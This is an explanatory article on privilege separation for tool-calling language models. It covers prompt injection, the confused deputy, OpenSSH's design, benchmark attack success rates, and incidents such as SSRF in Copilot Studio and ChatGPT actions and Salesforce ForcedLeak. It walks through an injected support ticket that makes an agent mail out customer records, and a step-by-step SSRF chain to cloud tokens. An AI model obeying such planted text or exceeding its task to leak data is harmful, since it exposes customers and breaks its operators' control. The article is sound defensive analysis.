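# Privilege separation for tool-calling language models inside organisations

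## How a language model acts on internal systems through tool calls

Privilege separation is a computer security technique. A programmer divides a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the permissions that another part holds, and connects the two through a narrow interface. Researchers and engineers now try to apply it to language models, because organisations connect these models to their databases, mail and internal services. A connected model reads a lot of text written by outsiders, and the text it reads also steers its behaviour. So anyone who can get the model to read their text may be able to make some use of the connected systems. How much depends on the software between the model and those systems, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

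### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on another system, it writes a structured request, called a *tool call*, which a surrounding program, the *runtime*, carries out. The runtime is ordinary software that holds the credentials. The model itself has no password or network connection and cannot open a database. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading the results before choosing the next step.

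In a hypothetical company, the support department runs an agent with four tools. `read_ticket` fetches a support ticket, `query_customer_db` looks up customer records, `fetch_url` retrieves a web page and `send_email` sends mail from the support address. An employee asks the agent to answer a customer's ticket about the status of her invoice.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps, which the support agent would follow. First, the developer describes each tool with a name, a sentence or two on when to use it, and a list of parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying which fields a piece of data must have and their types. The runtime then sends these descriptions to the model with the employee's request. OpenAI inserts them as text into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and bills for them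 as input.

The model then replies with a request instead of prose. Once it has read the ticket and knows who the customer is, the request might look like this:

```
{"name": "query_customer_db",
 "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-1042", "record": "invoices"}}
```

Nothing has happened in the database yet. The runtime parses the request, finds the function of that name in its own code and runs it, logging in with a stored password that the model never receives. When OpenAI launched the feature, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described this division of labour as "Your code executes the function". The runtime then adds the result to the conversation, labelled with the call's identifier, and sends the tool descriptions, original request, call and result back to the model. The model writes either a final answer or another call. Handling the invoice ticket takes three calls (read the ticket,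 query the database, send the reply) and runs the model four times.

By default the runtime checks little besides the form of a tool call. OpenAI's strict mode reliably makes the arguments fit the schema, so `customer_id` will be a string if the schema requires one. But a schema can't check whether C-1042 is the customer who wrote the ticket. Unless a developer adds that check, whoever controls the model's output controls which records the runtime fetches. OpenAI also advises developers not to let the model fill in arguments that the program already knows, such as the order number in a refund function, which code can supply. OpenAI offers this as advice on reliability, but it also prevents an attacker from choosing those arguments through the model.

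### From function calling to the Model Context Protocol

This arrangement dates from June 2023, when OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a function would help and to write the request for it. The examples in the announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), included a function that sends email and one that runs a database query, so use with internal systems was anticipated from the start. OpenAI also warned that instructions in untrusted tool output can lead the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before the program sends an email, posts online or buys something. A model that works as a support agent can hardly follow the first part of this advice, because it has to read messages from strangers.

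Function calling left every developer to write a separate connector for every system. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol meant to replace these connectors (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Agents use MCP to connect to separate programs, called MCP servers, that offer tools. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Postgres, among others. By July 2026 the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across their main development kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

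Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work of a single runtime among three roles. The *host* is the application that contains the conversation with the model. The host creates one *client* for each server, and each client passes messages only to its own server. The *server* offers tools and connects to the systems behind them. If the support company adopted MCP, it might run one server in front of the customer database and another in front of its mail system, and the database password would then move from the host to the first server.

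A tool in MCP has much the same description as in function calling: the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), lists a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. The call itself also looks familiar, a message with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments. Since the July 2026 version, the method and the tool's name travel in the headers of the web request too, so that a gateway on the way to the server can route or authorise a call without opening the message body. (How a server learns on whose behalf a call arrives is the subject of separate rules on authorisation.)

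Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the host keeps the full history and enforces the security policy. This limits what a server can read, but it does much less to limit what a server can influence, because the host feeds the results from all the servers to the same model. A sentence that came in through the ticket server can therefore influence the next call to the database server. The tools chapter of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but an implementer can leave this out.

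### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that the model reads, to make it depart from the task its user or operator gave it. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them where a tool will later fetch them, such as in a web page, a document or a support ticket. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat and on applications they had built for the purpose. Indirect injection is more awkward for an organisation because the attacker needs no account on any internal system and can submit the text through a public contact form.

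The attack works because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts an agent's inputs by how far the designer can trust them. It classes the standing instructions and the user's request as trusted, tool outputs as untrusted, and training data and reference material from a retrieval database as somewhere in between. Conventional software would receive each of these through a separate channel. An agent keeps them all in a single context, the text that the model processes as one sequence. Separators mark where one input ends and the next begins, but they are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat what follows them only as data.

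Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) places this in an old family of flaws. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a string of data so long that part of it runs as commands. In SQL injection, text entered into a form becomes part of a database command. The comparison is tempting because programmers know how to fix SQL injection. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that a parameterised query keeps the instruction apart from the input, so the database engine cannot interpret any input as an instruction.

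*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the comparison between the two attacks because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark the data for it, or run a detector over incoming text, but the NCSC says these methods all add the distinction on top of the underlying technology. The agency prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that another party tricks into using its legitimate authority on that party's behalf.

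In a small demonstration, the security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a deliberate flaw. The tool that fetched patient histories had access to every patient's record and accepted any patient number the model gave it, so a logged-in patient could get someone else's file by asking for it. The researchers then added a line to the system message restricting the assistant to the current patient, and the same request failed. But when they gave the assistant a document containing hidden instructions, it fetched the other patient's file. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the ease of the attack is weak evidence about current models. Their fix works whatever the model does, because the tool itself now compares the patient number with the logged-in user's identity and rejects the request if they differ.

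### The support agent's trust boundaries

At the invented company, the ticket contains a message that the customer received from someone else and pasted below her question. An attacker wrote that message, and part of it tells the agent to look up other customers' records and mail them to an outside address. The table shows who can put text into each part of the system and what each part has permission to do.

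| Part | Whose text it contains or returns | Permission it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System message and tool descriptions | The company's developers | None |
| Request | The support employee | None |
| Model | Everyone in this column, through the context | None; it can only write tool calls |
| Runtime | The company's developers | All the credentials below |
| `read_ticket` | Anyone who submits a ticket, or whose words a customer pastes into one | Read every ticket |
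| `query_customer_db` | Staff, and customers wherever a record has a free-text field | Read every customer's record |
| `fetch_url` | Whoever runs the web page | Send web requests from a server inside the company's network |
| `send_email` | The mail system (a delivery notice) | Send mail as the support department to any address |

The model's context contains both the company's text and text from outsiders, and nothing there enforces the boundary between them. The permissions are all in the runtime. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it writes a call to `query_customer_db` with other customers' numbers, and the runtime executes it because the database account may read every record. The model then writes a call to `send_email` with the attacker's address. Both calls have the correct form and use valid logins, and the attacker has not broken into any system. The runtime's log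 would show a support agent looking up customers and sending email, as it normally does.

Some tools are more dangerous than others. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, sorted 69 tools from a set of simulated workplaces by hand. Forty-four only read the user's own data, and 24 wrote something or acted on the outside world. The remaining tool, which fetched web pages, was put in its own class because a web address can carry data out to whoever runs the site. Shavit reasons that an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. By this sorting, `read_ticket` and `query_customer_db` are the support agent's less dangerous tools. `fetch_url` looks like a tool for reading but belongs with `send_email`, because both can send data out. The company cannot simply remove `send_email`, because the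 customer is waiting for an email.

### How researchers measure a defence

Researchers judge defences by two numbers. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Neither number is very informative alone, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete any task that needs a tool.

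Shavit's simulated workplaces come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to measure both. Its four environments are an office suite with mail and calendar, the workplace chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each holds invented data that the agent's tools can read and change. The benchmark contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 240 pairs in the office suite (40 tasks times 6 goals), 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking, or 629 in total. In each pair, the attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page.

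Ordinary code determines the outcome by checking the environment after the run, for example whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Some earlier benchmarks used a second language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent finishes the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted.

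The benchmark has since grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes runs of 13 models from six providers on the same four environments. Many comparisons still use the original 629 pairs. By Shavit's count, the attacker succeeded in 300 of these, or 47.7%, in the logged runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no added defence. Success rates varied widely by environment and attack goal. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 92% in the Slack environment, perhaps because attackers there control a large part of what the tools return, while one two-part goal in the travel environment never succeeded.

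An attack success rate measures an agent against a particular set of attacks, so it may not hold for others. Changes in wording alone can shift it a lot. Debenedetti and colleagues found that success fell from 45.8% to 23.7% when the injected text addressed the model by the wrong name, and that picking the best of four phrasings for each case raised it by about ten points over the best single phrasing. More fundamentally, they argue, a fixed list of attacks is misleading because a developer can easily build a fragile defence that stops every attack on it. Defences should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the text to get around it. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use automated search to find effective text, but most evaluations of defences still rely on hand-written templates.

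A low attack success rate also offers less protection when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a defence lets through 1% of attacks and the attacker can file any number of tickets. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries would be $1-(1-0.01)^n$, which is about 63% for a hundred tickets. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails once will often fail again, but the attacker can change the text between attempts.

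A defence's test results depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the choice of attacks. One simple defence in the AgentDojo study had the model pick the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, which cut attack success to 7.5%. Much of that gain came from pairing user tasks that only required reading with attacks that required writing. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so restricting the tools could not prevent it. The support agent is such a case, because answering the ticket and stealing the records both require the customer database and outgoing mail. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks state the whole task in the user's prompt, whereas real agents often have to read something first to learn what to do next. A defence that makes the agent ignore what it reads therefore scores very well on such a benchmark but fails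 at ordinary work.

Fixed attacks also become less effective as models change. When Shavit ran a live pilot with a current agent, the attacks never succeeded, even without a defence. The pilot could not show whether a defence helps, so all of the study's security figures come from replaying the old GPT-4o logs. Models have probably become harder to fool with stock phrasings, but Shavit did not test attacks adapted to the defence, so the pilot is poor evidence about an attacker who has studied one company's agent and tailors attacks to it.

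## What privilege separation is, and why agents need it

The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", alluding to a 1970s accident with a compiler. The compiler worked as its programmers intended, but it destroyed its owner's billing records because it used its own permissions on a user's behalf.

### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file in the system directory, SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the destination for his debugging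 output. Because the compiler had permission to write to BILL, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the code was written, and some users were allowed to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe when the engineers widened the compiler's permissions.

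According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence to write in SYSX, and it could not specify which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it one for his own output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not direct the compiler to it.

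The compiler's licence is a case of *ambient authority*, meaning permissions that a program can use just by naming a resource, without showing who asked or why. The support agent's database tool works the same way. The customer number C-1042 is only a name, and the database checks only that the runtime has logged in with the right password, so it would return the record of C-1043 too. The runtime's login corresponds to the licence in Hardy's example, the record of the customer who wrote the ticket to STAT, and all other customers' records to BILL. With capabilities, the company's code would look up who wrote the ticket and give the model a reference to that customer's record, and the model could not write a valid request for any other.

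The agent is a worse deputy than the compiler in two ways. First, Tymshare's user controlled only the file name and could only make the compiler write debugging output to that file, whereas an attacker who steers a model can influence which tools it calls, with what arguments and in what order. Second, a programmer could find the line of code where the user's file name entered the compiler, but when a model writes a customer number, nothing attached to the number records whether the employee's request or a pasted message led to it.

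### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes privilege separation, which divides a program so that an error in an unprivileged part can't give an attacker unauthorised privileges. The researchers built it into OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. An SSH server has to process whatever strangers on the internet send it. Throughout the session, it also needs superuser permission, which gives it control over the whole machine, for tasks such as creating terminals and proving the server's identity.

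In their design, each new connection gets two processes. The privileged one, the *monitor*, starts an unprivileged *child* that handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused account and has an empty directory in place of the file system. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request, carries it out and returns the result. Provos and colleagues deliberately kept this interface narrow. For instance, the child can request the signature it needs to prove the server's identity, but it can't request the private key used to make that signature.

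The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At first the child may make only two kinds of request, both related to exchanging encryption keys. It may then request a check that a user name is valid, and it may submit a password only after that check. The monitor checks the password itself, so an attacker who has taken over the child can't just report that the login succeeded. If the child makes a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, a new child runs with only that user's permissions.

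After the split, 17,589 lines of code (67.7%) ran without privileges and 8,391 lines (32.3%) kept them, counting the encryption and compression libraries. A quarter of OpenSSH's own code kept them. The programmers changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and logins took no longer than before. If bugs are spread evenly through the code, two thirds of them can no longer be used to escalate privileges, though Provos and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Real bugs are better evidence, because the design limited the damage from several serious ones. These included some that nobody knew about when the design was built, and a flaw in the zlib compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Brumley and Song later built Privtrans, a tool that automates this kind of split and needs only a few annotations from the programmer.

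On paper, a tool-calling agent already follows this design, with the model as the child and the runtime as the monitor. But OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a short list of requests, each at its proper stage, whereas a runtime without added checks executes any well-formed tool call. Such a runtime keeps the database password from an attacker who controls the model, but still lets him use the database through tool calls.

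A narrow interface is also harder to design for an agent. A monitor can check whether a password is correct, but it has no comparable test for an email to a customer, because whether the company should send that text to that address depends on a conversation the attacker may have helped to write. Some designs therefore also divide the model's work between a planner that chooses tool calls and a reader that processes untrusted text.

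### Least privilege, sandboxing and separation of duties

Three other security measures resemble privilege separation closely enough for a company to mistake one for another.

*Least privilege* is a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. As Provos and colleagues put it, programs and users should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". The support agent can satisfy this principle without privilege separation. If the company let it only read tickets, look up customers and send them email, it would have only the permissions its job requires, but those would still be enough for the theft. OpenSSH separates privileges but doesn't satisfy least privilege, because its monitor runs as superuser, which gives it far more privilege than it needs to sign a message or check a password.

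*Sandboxing* confines a process from the outside by limiting the files, system calls or network addresses it can use. The company could run the whole agent in a sandbox that allows connections only to the ticket system, the customer database and the mail server, but this would not stop the theft of customer records, which uses only those three. Provos and colleagues found the same weakness in sandboxes for login servers. A sandbox has no information about whether a user has authenticated, so it must allow everything an authenticated user might do. Privilege separation also has a gap, because a hijacked OpenSSH child can still open connections to other machines on the local network. Provos and colleagues suggest adding a sandbox to restrict those connections.

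*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive operation between two people so that neither can complete it alone. If the support agent could also issue refunds and a supervisor had to approve each one, refunds would have separation of duties. But the same model would still read strangers' tickets and be able to email out customer records, so its privileges would not be separated. OpenSSH separates privileges but lets in anyone with a valid password, without a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder also listed a principle called "separation of privilege", by which they meant that a lock should need two keys. Despite its name, that principle is closer to separation of duties than to what Provos and colleagues built.

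### The argument for separating an agent's privileges

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
2. The model may obey any text it reads.
3. The runtime executes the model's tool calls with authority $A$.
4. So the attacker can exercise any part of $A$ that the model can invoke.

Here $A$ stands for everything the runtime's credentials permit. The end of the conclusion limits this to actions that some tool offers. The support agent's database account may have permission to delete records, but if no tool offers deletion, the model can't delete them. A tool that accepted free-form database commands would remove this limit. If, as Shavit reasoned, an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

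The first premise is hard to deny for an agent that answers tickets. It also applies to an agent that only reads requests typed by employees, because employees paste in text from elsewhere, and customer records often have fields that the customers filled in themselves. But the premise can be true of an agent as a whole and false of one component. If the component that chooses the tool calls never sees the ticket's text, an attacker can influence it only through what the other components pass to it.

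The third premise describes a default that a developer can change. When Quarkslab repaired its medical assistant, it made the tool itself check the patient number. This limited the part of $A$ that the model could invoke to one patient's file.

The second premise is the contested one. It requires only that an attacker can find some text that produces the tool call he wants often enough to be worth his trouble, even if most attempts fail. Whether he can is an empirical question, and the answer differs from model to model, so better training might make the premise false. If it did, most companies could avoid the expense of dividing their agents.

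### Could better training make models immune?

The evidence for this objection has become much stronger. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card, the safety report released with the model. One test came from the security company Gray Swan, which had worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan collected 1,130 attacks that people had written in a competition and that worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

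Other developers have since reported low rates too. In October, OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Sol, blocked 97.13% of indirect injections, so about one in 35 got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, covers models released as late as November 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The figure was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. So the objection holds at best for certain models, and a company that hosts its own open model may not get that protection.

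Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks were also a fixed collection, and nobody wrote them specifically to target Opus 5. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) supports Debenedetti and colleagues' warning about such tests. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules), adapting its methods to each defence. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The group used automated attacks that tried a text, scored the result and revised the text accordingly. It also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences.

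Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Attack success rates rose from as little as 1% to over 95% against two defences that rely on careful prompting. One uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Of four detectors meant to flag malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

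It is less clear how much of this carries over to Opus 5. Only three of the twelve defences changed the model's training, and one of those was aimed at jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes feedback that a stranger filing support tickets would not get, such as a detector's confidence score. They also point out that training against attacks optimised during the training itself did make image-recognition models robust. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a step in that direction, an automated attacker trained through self-play that the company uses to make its models more robust. The study is evidence against relying on a model or a filter, but it is not evidence about how well privilege separation works, because none of the twelve defences divided permissions.

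Anthropic accepts the criticism of fixed tests and also ran adaptive ones. In coding tasks, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against the previous version, Opus 4.8. This is progress, although the attacker had trained on earlier models, so it was weaker than one trained directly on Opus 5. However, Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get so many attempts or know the target so well.

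The most striking result is for agents that operate a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The model had two external safeguards in that test, one that inspects incoming tool results and one that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios. Blocking tool calls limits what the runtime will execute and does not change the second premise, so it is closer to privilege separation than to better training. The sample is also small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of situations, at 95% confidence.

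Resistance to attacks in one setting also doesn't reliably predict resistance in another. Claude Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's collection, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but in the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded against it in 71 of 129 scenarios. The first figure would have misled a support company that wanted the model to read web pages. PromptArmor claims that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built around office tasks, succeeded against the leading models of every provider, but it sells security products and so has a commercial interest in finding such failures.

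### What a low success rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an attacker's chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, that chance reaches 50% after about 346 tickets, which a script could submit through a public contact form in an afternoon. Published results show that the formula overestimates the success of attackers who only repeat themselves. The table compares measured success over repeated attempts with the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate. Its third row uses an older test by Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

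| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's collection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's collection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) within 200 | 67% |

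The measured figures are lower every time, and the coding tasks show why. The attacker succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts, or 0.56%. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They broke only 13, because they clustered in scenarios where the model was weak. In an extreme case, if an attack always worked on one agent in twenty and never on the others, the average success rate would be 5%, and a hundred attempts on each agent would still break only 5% of them.

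The average may understate the support company's risk, because its agent is one particular deployment and the company usually can't tell whether it is among the weak ones. In the 13 scenarios that broke, the success rate was about 1.7% per attempt, three times the average. At that rate, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 97% chance of getting in. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. By learning from failed attempts, Nasr and colleagues raised attack success rates against defences from about 1% to over 95%, an increase that no calculation from the initial 1% would have predicted.

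The risk is roughly the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it can do. Training reduces the chance of success, and privilege separation reduces the damage. If the support agent only drafted replies for an employee to check and send, an attack success rate like Opus 5's might be low enough that dividing the agent wouldn't be worth the effort. With the permissions the agent has in the example, though, one successful attack could expose the whole customer base. The attacker doesn't have to target this company, because, as Anthropic points out, one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

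## How an attacker moves from the model into the internal network

An attacker's gain from steering an agent depends on what the agent's tools can reach, which may be much more than the developers had in mind. The support agent's runtime is on a server inside the company's network, where other machines accept connections from it that they would refuse from the internet. Security engineers call it a *pivot* when an attacker uses a system he already has access to to reach others behind the same network boundary.

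Four routes lead from the model to internal systems, and each gives the attacker something different:

- A tool that fetches web addresses from inside the network lets him send requests to internal services.
- A tool that returns internal data gives him a copy of the data, provided another tool can send it out.
- A tool that runs code gives him a program of his own on one of the company's machines.
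- A flaw in the connector (the software between the model and the systems it uses, such as an MCP server) can give him other users' credentials.

Some of these attacks are not pivots in the strict sense. An attacker who gets the support agent to email him the customer records never moves to a second machine, and may have no reason to.

### Fetching addresses inside the network

The company intends `fetch_url` for public web pages, but the requests come from the company's own server, so they can also go to addresses that outsiders cannot reach. When an attacker makes a server send a request to such an address, it is called *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). The flaw is older than tool-calling models. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio*, a report by the security company Tenable, explains that it tends to arise where an application fetches data from outside services, as many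 machine-learning products do.

A common target is the cloud metadata service. Virtual machines rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google come with a small web service that gives programs on the machine information about its configuration. It can also issue access tokens, which are strings that prove the machine's identity to other cloud services for a limited time, so programmers don't have to store a password in their code. The metadata service itself requires no password because it was designed on the assumption that only programs on the machine can reach it. This is another example of ambient authority, since a program can get a token just by sending a request from that machine.

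Suppose the text pasted into the customer's ticket tells the agent to look up a certain address before answering. The attack would then have four steps:

1. **The request.** The model writes a `fetch_url` call with the address of the metadata service, and the runtime sends the request from its own machine.
2. **The metadata service.** The request comes from the right machine, so the service answers it.
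3. **The token.** The answer contains a short-lived token for the machine's identity. The runtime adds it to the model's context as if it were the text of a web page.
4. **The next service.** The model sends a further request with the token attached, perhaps to the storage service that holds the company's backups. The storage service accepts the token and returns the files.

The example's plain `fetch_url` might fail at the second step. Tenable explains that Microsoft's metadata service answers only requests with a particular header (a line of information sent with a web request) and rejects requests that seem to come through an intermediary. A tool that accepts only an address can't supply the header. It also can't attach the token in the fourth step, although the attacker could have `send_email` deliver the token to him and try it from his own computer. A more flexible tool, built to call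 any web service the agent might need, must also accept headers, which makes this protection much weaker.

If the attack works, it removes two limits on what a hijacked model can do. The model normally never receives a credential, but now it has one in its context. The attacker also could previously use the runtime's authority only in the ways its tools allowed. Programs control many internal services through web requests, so a tool that can send any web request exposes all of those services.

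Tenable's researchers carried out the whole sequence in 2024 against Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom chatbots. A builder can choose phrases that make the chatbot perform an action, such as sending a web request. Copilot Studio blocked requests aimed directly at the metadata service, but it did not check the destination again when an outside server redirected the request to another address. It also let the builder control the request headers enough to get past the metadata service's own protections.

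The returned configuration data was not very sensitive, but the researchers could also get tokens. They used one to list what the machine's identity could access in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and found an internal database whose master keys they could read. A firewall blocked connections to this database from outside Microsoft's infrastructure. Copilot Studio ran inside that infrastructure, so the researchers sent their database requests through the chatbot and got read and write access. They could also reach other machines on the same local network without restriction.

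Several customers shared this infrastructure. Tenable found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but did not establish how much damage someone with write access could have done. Microsoft classed the flaw as a critical information disclosure. Tenable reported it on 21 June 2024, and its advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, lists Copilot Studio as affected until 31 July, with no action required from customers. Tenable's report gives the flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as CVE-2024-38206, while the advisory lists CVE-2024-7790. The researchers had exploited the same missing check in three other Microsoft products: Azure AI Studio, Azure ML Studio and Azure Health Bot.

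OpenAI had a similar flaw in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes. A custom GPT can call outside services through "actions" that its builder defines, and OpenAI's code did not properly validate the addresses that builders supplied. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* (November 2025), Jacob Krut, a security engineer, was building a custom GPT when he used this flaw to reach the Azure metadata service and obtain a token for ChatGPT's own identity. The token could have given him access to the cloud infrastructure under ChatGPT, although it is unclear how much. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it.

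FastGPT, a platform for building agents, had a check to block requests to the metadata service, but it could be bypassed. The security company Rapid7 describes the flaw, CVE-2026-42345, in versions up to 4.14.11. The code compared the text of each address with a fixed list of forbidden ones, but at least seven other ways of writing the same address did not match the list. FastGPT also had a broader check for private addresses, but it was off by default. No patch was available when Rapid7 published its description. A sounder check would look at which machine an address leads to, however the address is written, and would do so again after every redirect. The company running the agent can also block the connection in the network itself, where a mistake in the agent's code can't undo the restriction.

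Criminals look for SSRF flaws in AI software. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports that the security company Veriti counted 10,479 attempts in one week, all from a single internet address, to exploit CVE-2024-27564, a flaw in an open-source chat program unconnected to OpenAI's service. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the attackers targeted financial organisations and US government bodies. The count does not show whether any attempts succeeded. The program was also not a tool-calling agent, and the attackers sent their requests straight to it without having to persuade a model to act.

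### Reading internal data and sending it out

An attacker who only wants data doesn't need to reach other machines if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The support agent has all three, and so did Agentforce, the agent product of Salesforce, whose software many companies use to keep customer records.

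Companies can put a Salesforce form on their website for potential customers to leave their details. In 2025 the security company Noma found that a stranger could use this form to submit instructions for an Agentforce agent. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, a routine task, it would collect customer data and attach it to a request to an outside server, as SecurityWeek describes. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

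Agentforce had a policy that allowed requests only to trusted addresses, but Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire, so anyone could have registered it and received the data. Noma, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also blamed weak validation of the text in the agent's context and a model with too much freedom to act. Hardy had objected to lists of forbidden files because somebody has to keep them up to date, and ForcedLeak shows that a list of permitted destinations has the same weakness.

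Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Noma's findings became public on 25 September. The fix does not prevent the model from following a stranger's instructions, but it makes doing so less useful to the stranger. A support company could not copy this fix exactly, because its agent has to write to customers at any email provider. It could instead have the runtime send each reply only to the address on the customer's account.

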